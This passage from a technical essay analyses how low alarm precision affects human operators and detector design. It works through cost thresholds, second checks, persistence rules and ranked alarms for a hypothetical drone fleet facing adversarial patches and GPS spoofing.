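Precision affects how well operators check an alarm, as well as whether they check it at all. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers now call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues assembled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and reported that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40% in a range of tasks. People mostly remain as able to distinguish targets from other objects, but they require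 more evidence before reporting a target, and they raise fewer false alarms.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

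The effect may be larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

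For an officer who checks alarms, the share of targets is the detector's precision. The fleet's detector raises about 1,010 alarms a week, of which 9.5 are true. Suppose that in a balanced test the officers recognised 90% of attacks and mistook 5% of benign tracks for attacks. At those rates they would confirm 8.6 attacks and 50 benign tracks a week. If the rarity of attacks made them less willing to confirm alarms and their detection rate fell to 65%, the normal-distribution model applied earlier to AutoDetect gives a false-positive rate of 0.55%. They would then confirm 6.2 attacks and 5.5 benign tracks a week. Precision after the check would be 53% instead of 15%, but the officers would reject more than a third of the attacks that the detector had caught. An engineer who assumed that the officers kept their balanced-test accuracy would therefore underestimate precision and overestimate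 the number of attacks confirmed.

It is uncertain how much this would affect drone crews, partly because they may not get the same feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only if people learned after each answer whether it was right. An officer who rejects an alarm on a painted truck may never find out whether that was correct. But the mammography specialists showed the effect in clinical work, where nobody tells them right away whether each answer is correct.

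Some laboratory misses also come from habit, when people who have repeatedly pressed the "no target" key press it again despite a target. They can catch such errors if allowed to correct their last answer. Inattention is another cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials, and put their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

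The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, such as slowing people down or having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

### Student pilots and false GPS signals

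Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, studied pilots who faced attacks with no alarm. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna three times, and each time a script falsified readings on the main flight display. False distances and headings led towards the wrong airport on the first flight, and towards the wrong one of two parallel runways on the second, an approach in bad weather. On the third flight, the displayed airspeed fell to zero soon after take-off.

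The pilots took 47 seconds on average to react. All of them seem to have first suspected a faulty radio or navigation instrument. The beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most experienced group averaged 42. Durieux and colleagues call this difference significant, but the critical value they quote does not fit a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups, so the benefit of experience is uncertain.

Suspecting a broken instrument was reasonable, because instruments do fail and a real Cessna measures airspeed with a pressure sensor that false satellite signals do not affect. The simulator also could not falsify the map, so on the first flight a pilot who looked at it could see the aircraft's true position.

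Every flight in the study included an attack, so the results can't show how often pilots would wrongly suspect spoofing on a normal flight. Durieux and colleagues think an alarm would probably have helped the pilots reach the right diagnosis. That seems likely for a precise alarm, but if 99 in 100 spoofing alarms were false, a pilot would still have good reason to suspect the instrument first.

### Ignoring alarms can be rational

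The cry-wolf effect can be a reasonable response to frequent false alarms. Getty and colleagues judged their volunteers' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students earned two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. When 10% of alarms were true, a student who ignored them all was right about 90% of them and had more time for arithmetic. Training that student to respond more often would have lowered their score.

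That argument depends on the points, which made a missed bad container no worse than needless rework. Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring alarms may be rational in this sense but not safe. When their students could check, they checked far more alarms at 10% precision than at 90%, although guessing the more likely answer would have been wrong equally often in both cases. They apparently worried more about missing a bad container than about reworking a good one.

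Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied responses to hurricanes, and Schultz and colleagues (2010) studied responses to tornado warnings. Neither found clear evidence of a cry-wolf effect, though some other studies of weather warnings have. People who hear a hurricane warning can usually follow the forecast for hours before deciding what to do, and they know that ignoring a real one could kill them. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments also kept responding to alarms when they could check them. US missile-warning staff in 1979 and 1980 could also consult other data, and they kept evaluating alarms although none was real.

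### From students to soldiers

The experiments are good evidence that low precision changes behaviour. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to groups and gave every group the same detector, so the differences in response must come from the base rate. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often a soldier would ignore an alarm.

These experiments are a limited guide to how operators would respond to alarms for rare attacks, partly because the laboratory alarms were too precise. The lowest precision tested was 25% in the experiments by Getty and colleagues and by Bliss and colleagues, and 10% in those by Manzey and colleagues, compared with 0.9% for the drone fleet. The laboratory alarms were also too frequent. At 10% precision, the students tested by Manzey and colleagues had about three alarms a minute and a true one about every three minutes, in 13-minute blocks.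 Axelsson guessed that a security officer would give up if there were a hundred false alarms a day, but that guess is about boredom over weeks or months, which such short tests cannot measure.

The students also knew how good their alarm was. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the experimenters showed them the exact numbers of true and false alarms. A soldier who gets 100 alarms a year, of which one on average is real, would have a 37% chance of getting no real alarms in the first year. If the first 100 alarms were all false, the soldier could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of alarms are real, and would have no evidence that the detector had ever worked. Even with plenty of trials, people learn slowly. In a simulated maritime task that Schuler describes, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) found that people used an aid too little at first and were slow to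 adjust.

Higher stakes might make soldiers more careful than students playing for points. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that assigning targets different rewards helped people detect the rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. An army could also require soldiers to obey an attack alarm whatever they think of its precision, as airline crews normally must with a collision warning. But the busiest students went back to ignoring alarms when they had a third task, and a drone crew under fire has even more to do.

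Soldiers can't learn the precision of such an alarm from experience, so someone would have to tell them. In another experiment that Schuler describes, Wang and colleagues (2009) gave people an imperfect aid for telling friend from enemy in combat. Those who knew its precision relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. The researchers could state the precision because they had chosen the number of enemies, but an army would first have to estimate how often the enemy attacks its sensors.

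## When an alarm is worth acting on and how to improve it

An operator who knows that only one alarm in 100 is real still has to decide how to respond to the next one. The right response depends on the alarm's precision, the consequences of responding needlessly, and the damage a real attack would do.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability of an attack once the alarm has sounded. Let *C* be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and *L* the loss that responding to a real attack avoids, net of the cost of the response. Responding pays on average if:

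*p*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*C*

Rearranging gives the rule:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that a threshold of 0.1 means accepting nine false positives for each true one. That may suit a mild treatment such as statins, but major surgery needs a higher threshold.

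In the drone fleet's example week, the attack detector raised about 1,000 false alarms and 9.5 true ones. As an invented example, suppose that responding to a real attack saves the fleet 600 minutes of wasted work, and that another image always exposes an attack.

| Response | Cost if needless | Probability of attack needed | Weekly cost of needless responses | Weekly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
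| Take another image | 1 minute | 0.17% | 17 hours | 95 hours |
| Abort the mission | 60 minutes | 9.1% | 1,000 hours | 95 hours |

Taking another image after each alarm is clearly worthwhile, even though the alarms have a precision of 0.9%, meaning about 99 in 100 are false. Aborting the mission each time would waste 1,000 of the fleet's 2,500 weekly flight hours.

*L* is the hardest number to estimate. Officers may disagree about how bad it is to lose a drone or strike the wrong truck, and a response that comes too late avoids no loss. The rule also treats each alarm separately, although a needless check does more harm when other alarms are waiting.

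The same reasoning shows when a detector is worth having. In the fleet, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 198,000. If *L* is less than 105 times *C*, the officers should ignore every alarm. If *L* is more than about 198,000 times *C*, they should respond to every track, with or without an alarm. The detector improves their decisions only within the wide range between those limits. Millard and colleagues describe the equivalent test in medicine, which compares using a prediction model with treating everyone and with treating no one.

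### Break-even false-positive rates

Setting the two sides of the cost rule equal gives the highest false-positive rate at which responding to alarms still pays:

break-even FPR = TPR × [π / (1 − π)] × [*L* / *C*]

For the fleet, the break-even rate is 5.7% for taking another image in response to an alarm and 0.095% for aborting the mission. The detector's actual rate is 1%, which is low enough to justify taking another image but more than ten times too high to justify aborting the mission.

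The robot study *RESCUE* calculates a break-even rate from records of simulated robot arms. When a monitor predicts that an attempt at a task will fail, the system stops the arm, resets the scene and starts again. The study measures every cost in resets, and counts the time taken by a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. For one robot model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. About 13.7% of attempts fail, so the odds of failure are 0.159. The monitor catches 87.9% of the failures.
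2. A failed attempt runs for 220 time steps, but the monitor raises its alarm at step 133 on average. Stopping then saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets.
3. A false alarm costs one reset plus about 0.30 to complete the task afresh, minus 0.06 for the rest of the interrupted attempt. The total is 1.24 resets.
4. The break-even false-positive rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false-positive rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the cost of completing a task by 28% compared with never intervening. For another robot model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even only with a false-positive rate of at most 2.0% to 3.3%.

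These alarms were far more precise than the fleet's. The figures for the first robot imply that about 66% of its alarms were true, but the cost rule requires 93%, because a needless reset does nearly 14 times as much harm as a justified one prevents. Ignoring an alarm can therefore make sense even if it is usually right, as can taking a second look at one that is nearly always wrong.

A gentler response than resetting, in which the arm paused, let go of any object it was holding, backed away and carried on, cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4. Even so, acting on alarms wasn't clearly better than never intervening for any monitor. When the researchers weakened one robot model so that it failed more often, acting on a different monitor's alarms saved money in three of six tests.

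All the failures in *RESCUE* were attempts that ran out of time, so missing one wasted only time. If catching each failure had also prevented 1.15 resets' worth of damage, the break-even rate for the first robot would have been about 14%, and the same monitor would have been worth using.

### Hardening the model instead

Engineers can also train the perception model itself to resist manipulation, but such robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), weigh this loss of accuracy against the attacks it would prevent. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is equally accurate on manipulated and benign inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when:

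accuracy lost < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs attacked

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. At the fleet's base rate of 1 in 10,000, it could be only about 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. But if an error caused by an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, their equation allows a difference of about 0.94 points.

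Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models and should use cheaper protections, such as restricting who can submit inputs. They point out that a printed patch on a hat can defeat face recognition, but that something so obvious may draw more attention to the wearer. Vivid stripes on a truck might do the same. They make an exception for governments, because hostile states have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Their advice to companies therefore doesn't apply to a military fleet, though their formula still does.

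They also recommend checking random predictions to put an upper limit on how common attacks could be. If officers examined 300 random tracks and found no manipulation, they could be 95% confident that the base rate was below about 1%. At 12 checks an hour, that would take 25 hours. Showing that the base rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tracks and 2,500 hours. Random checks are therefore a practical way to rule out a high rate of attacks, but they take too long to measure a very low one. They also work only if the officers can recognise an attack.

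### Adding a second check

A second detector that examines only the tracks flagged by the first can remove many false alarms. Suppose the second detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It confirms 8.55 of the first detector's 9.5 true alarms a week. If the two detectors' errors are independent, it also confirms about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms, so precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, describes this as multiplying likelihood ratios. Here, the two detectors' ratios are 95 and 90, which gives a combined ratio of 8,550.

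The two detectors' errors may well not be independent. If one image classifier mistakes a tarpaulin for a printed patch, another probably will too. The second detector may wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary tracks but a much larger share of those the first has already wrongly flagged.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second confirms | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
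| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 46% |
| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 30% | 300 | 3% |
| 58% | 580 | 1.5% |

Strong dependence may be common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured correlations of 0.58 to 0.92 between redundant AI components. If the false alarms of two detectors with false-positive rates of 1% were correlated that strongly, the second would repeat 58% to 92% of the first's false alarms. The fleet's correlation could be quite different, because the paper measured parts of AI agents, not image detectors.

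Dependence can also help when there is an attack. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second detects a higher share of the cases the first has already caught. But in the fleet this could save at most one more true alarm a week, compared with hundreds of extra false ones.

The second check should therefore use different evidence. *Agentic Security* recommends a model from another provider, another kind of data, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. It treats two prompts to the same model as a single, slower detector. The medical paper *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* likewise favours a different test over repeating the first. For a suspect truck, a thermal camera might be a better check than another classifier on the same video, although fog could affect both cameras.

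When there are no data on how closely two tests agree, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* suggests trying a range of correlations. The fleet produces about 1,000 false alarms a week, so the officers could instead measure the overlap by running the second detector on one week's false alarms. If it confirmed 30% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, provided the alarms came from different objects.

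### When a second look is worthwhile

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a doctor should order another test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above an upper threshold, and otherwise test and base treatment on the result.

With a test that costs *T*, the thresholds are:

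lower = (FPR·*C* + *T*) / (FPR·*C* + TPR·*L*)

upper = [(1 − FPR)·*C* − *T*] / [(1 − FPR)·*C* + (1 − TPR)·*L*]

Suppose an officer can spend one minute of flight time taking another image, and will then abort the mission only if the second detector confirms the alarm. Aborting still wastes 60 minutes if there is no attack and saves 600 if there is one. If the two detectors' errors are independent, taking the image is the best choice when the alarm has between a 0.3% and a 49% chance of being true. An ordinary alarm has a 0.9% chance, so the officer should take the image.

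If the second detector confirms 30% of the first's false alarms, the lower threshold rises to 3.4%, and the officer should ignore the alarm. Even a confirmed alarm would have only a 3% chance of being true, too low to justify aborting, so the image would take a minute without changing the officer's decision.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) applies a similar rule to machines that test their own sensors. In the paper's simulation, a cart balances a pole using a camera, a motion sensor and a wheel sensor. If the estimated probability that an attacker controls a sensor lies between two thresholds, the cart makes a small extra movement to reveal whether that sensor's readings are false. An engineer might program a drone to turn slightly and check that its satellite position changes as expected. The turn takes the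 drone briefly off course, so it makes sense only when there is real doubt about whether the position readings are false.

### Waiting for more evidence

Operators can also wait to see whether an alarm continues. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) studies how long a security team should wait before acting on a suspected intruder.

The paper uses dynamic programming to calculate the best waiting time, taking into account how each decision affects later ones. Because the result is hard to apply in many situations, it also derives a simpler "myopic" policy that ignores those effects. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one. It also outperformed two common approaches, a policy based on Bayes' theorem and "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

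Waiting to act on an alarm is worthwhile only if an attack would do little harm in the meantime. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated alarms from oil-well instruments that could be faulty, affected by weather or under attack. The software correctly identified 42% of attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later. Waiting reduced the average cost from 3.18 to 2.56 units, on a scale where ignoring an attack counts as 60.

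However, their model did not include any damage done during those six hours. They calculate that acting immediately would lead to a smaller loss if an attack did more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage an hour, which is less than 1% of the loss from ignoring it. Many real attacks would probably do more damage than that. Six hours is also far longer than a drone is likely to keep a moving truck in view.

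### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tested one on a detector for self-driving cars. The detector compares the movement shown by satellite navigation with the movement measured by the car's own sensors. False satellite signals gradually make the two disagree.

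| Suspicious readings required in a row | False-positive rate | Delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.0 seconds |
| 8 | 0.27% | 3.5 seconds |
| 11 | 0.13% | 5.5 seconds |

Going from three readings to 11 cut the false-positive rate by a factor of nearly six but added 4.5 seconds of delay. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 90 metres in that time.

The improvement is much smaller than it would be if errors were independent. In that case, a rate of 0.75% for three false positives in a row would mean that about 20% of individual readings were false positives, and eight in a row would occur only about 0.0002% of the time. The measured rate for eight was more than 1,000 times higher, so the errors must tend to persist. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a test can eventually identify even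 a rare condition, but only if the results are independent given the condition.

A persistence rule therefore works well against false alarms caused by brief glitches, such as one badly compressed frame, but poorly against those caused by a tarpaulin that looks suspicious in every frame. It can also miss an attack that lasts only a few frames or comes and goes.

Software can allow for persistent errors by giving less weight to repeated alarms. Andersson and Dán model the chance of a false alarm as depending on whether there was an alarm at the previous step. Suppose a detector that has just raised an alarm has a 95% chance of raising another if there is an attack and a 90% chance if there is not. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of attack by only 1.06. Software that treated the alarms as independent might multiply the odds by 95 again.

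Sabir and colleagues also compared their detector with a simpler one on one continuous drive that included two spoofing attacks. The simpler detector used an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a vehicle's position from its earlier movement.

| Detector | Separate false alarms | Delay, first attack | Delay, second attack | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 2 | 16 seconds | 54 seconds | 35 seconds |
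| Kalman filter | 0 | 22 seconds | 29 seconds | 25.5 seconds |

Both detectors found both attacks, but the simpler one, a Kalman filter, raised no false alarms and was faster on average. The new detector's false-positive rate was 12.7% on this drive, compared with 0.27% in the earlier test at the same settings. The drive included only 231 normal readings, which is too few to show that the Kalman filter seldom raises false alarms. The result still suggests trying a simple detector before a complex one.

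### Thresholds that follow the threat level

When attacks become more likely, an operator can justify responding to weaker evidence. Combining the cost rule with the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood ratio that a detector's score must reach:

likelihood ratio > [*C* / *L*] × [(1 − π) / π]

The cost ratio for aborting a mission is 1 to 10, meaning a needless abort does one-tenth as much harm as a missed attack. In an ordinary week, when the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the score must be at least 1,000 times as likely under attack as without one to justify aborting. During the two-hour assault described earlier, when 2% of tracks were manipulated, a score 4.9 times as likely under attack would be enough.

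A fixed threshold would be too low in the first case or too high in the second. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that the threshold should be an economic setting that operators can change as the stakes rise, rather than a constant built in by engineers. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) found that adjusting an intrusion detector over time cost significantly less than using a fixed setting and varying only the waiting time.

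Lowering the threshold also limits the damage an undetected attack can do. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) studied this in 1,000 randomly generated control systems. The paper's limit on the error an attacker can cause falls linearly with the threshold. In many of the systems, setting the threshold a quarter below the level that would prevent all false alarms barely increased the number of false alarms. Setting it high enough to prevent them all can therefore allow a larger error while avoiding very few false alarms.

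The threat-level estimate should reflect conditions such as region and raid size, and it has to come from intelligence reports, confirmed attacks or other evidence besides unconfirmed alarms. If unconfirmed alarms raised the estimate, the alarm threshold would drop, which would produce more alarms and raise the estimate again. An adversary may also provoke alarms on purpose. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this as small changes to benign data that trigger disruptive responses.

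### Ranking alarms instead of announcing them

If officers can check only a fixed number of tracks, the system can list the most suspicious ones instead of sounding an alarm for each. Suppose an officer has 20 hours a week, enough for 240 checks. Checking 240 of the week's 1,009 alarms at random would find two or three attacks. If seven attacks scored among the top 240, working down the list would find all seven, provided the officer recognised them.

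A badly chosen threshold affects ranking less than it affects alarms. In *RESCUE*, the monitor that far exceeded its false-alarm target was still good at ranking failures above successes. Its alarms were too frequent to act on, but an operator could have used its scores to choose which attempts to inspect first.

The list shows which tracks are most suspicious but not whether any of them is an attack. The officer would make 240 checks a week whether there were no attacks or 1,000. Ranking also works best when the officer can compare many tracks before choosing which to check, so it suits an overnight review better than a live warning.

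### Known attacks and general anomalies

Some detectors look for patterns from known attacks, while others flag anything unusual. Axelsson notes that detectors that look for known patterns can detect known attacks quickly but struggle with new ones and need frequent updates. Early researchers suggested combining the two kinds.

The drone fleet could combine a specialized detector with a general one if operators responded differently to each. Suppose a detector trained on captured patches and photographs of striped trucks catches half of the ten weekly attacks and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 benign tracks. It would raise five true alarms and one false one each week, a precision of 83%, which is high enough to justify aborting a mission. The general detector's 1,000 alarms could go into a ranked list for slower checking. The other half of the attacks, which use unfamiliar patterns, would get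 only this slower check, and an enemy who learned this could keep changing the pattern.

Training a detector on attacks is not enough if it never learns what harmless faults look like. Aljumaily and colleagues compared three approaches in their oilfield simulation, where the non-attacks included faulty instruments and weather effects:

| Approach | Attacks sent to the security team | Non-attacks sent to the security team |
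|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 100% | 64% |
| Detector trained on attacks and normal data | 99% | 59% |
| Classifier trained on attacks, faults, weather and normal data, with a cost rule | 89% | 18% |

The detector trained on attacks was only slightly more selective than the general one. The classifier that was also trained on faults and weather sent far fewer non-attacks to the security team but missed more attacks. For drones, the equivalent would be training on mud, tarpaulins, snow and compression errors, each with its own label.

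Most of the classifier's accuracy came from checking whether the readings were physically consistent, for example whether the flows from four wells added up to the total. A drone system could similarly check whether a truck's apparent size fits its distance from the camera. These checks need to be refitted for each site. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the software unchanged at a new simulated site, it raised 0.55 false alarms a day, 11 times the target. After they refitted the physical model using 60 normal three-day recordings from that site, the rate fell to 0.036 a day.

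An attacker can also study physical checks. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered seven sensors together so that the readings stayed almost consistent. The software raised an alarm in 45% of these attacks but almost never identified the cause as an attack, so an operator who trusted its diagnosis might have sent a repair crew instead of the security team.
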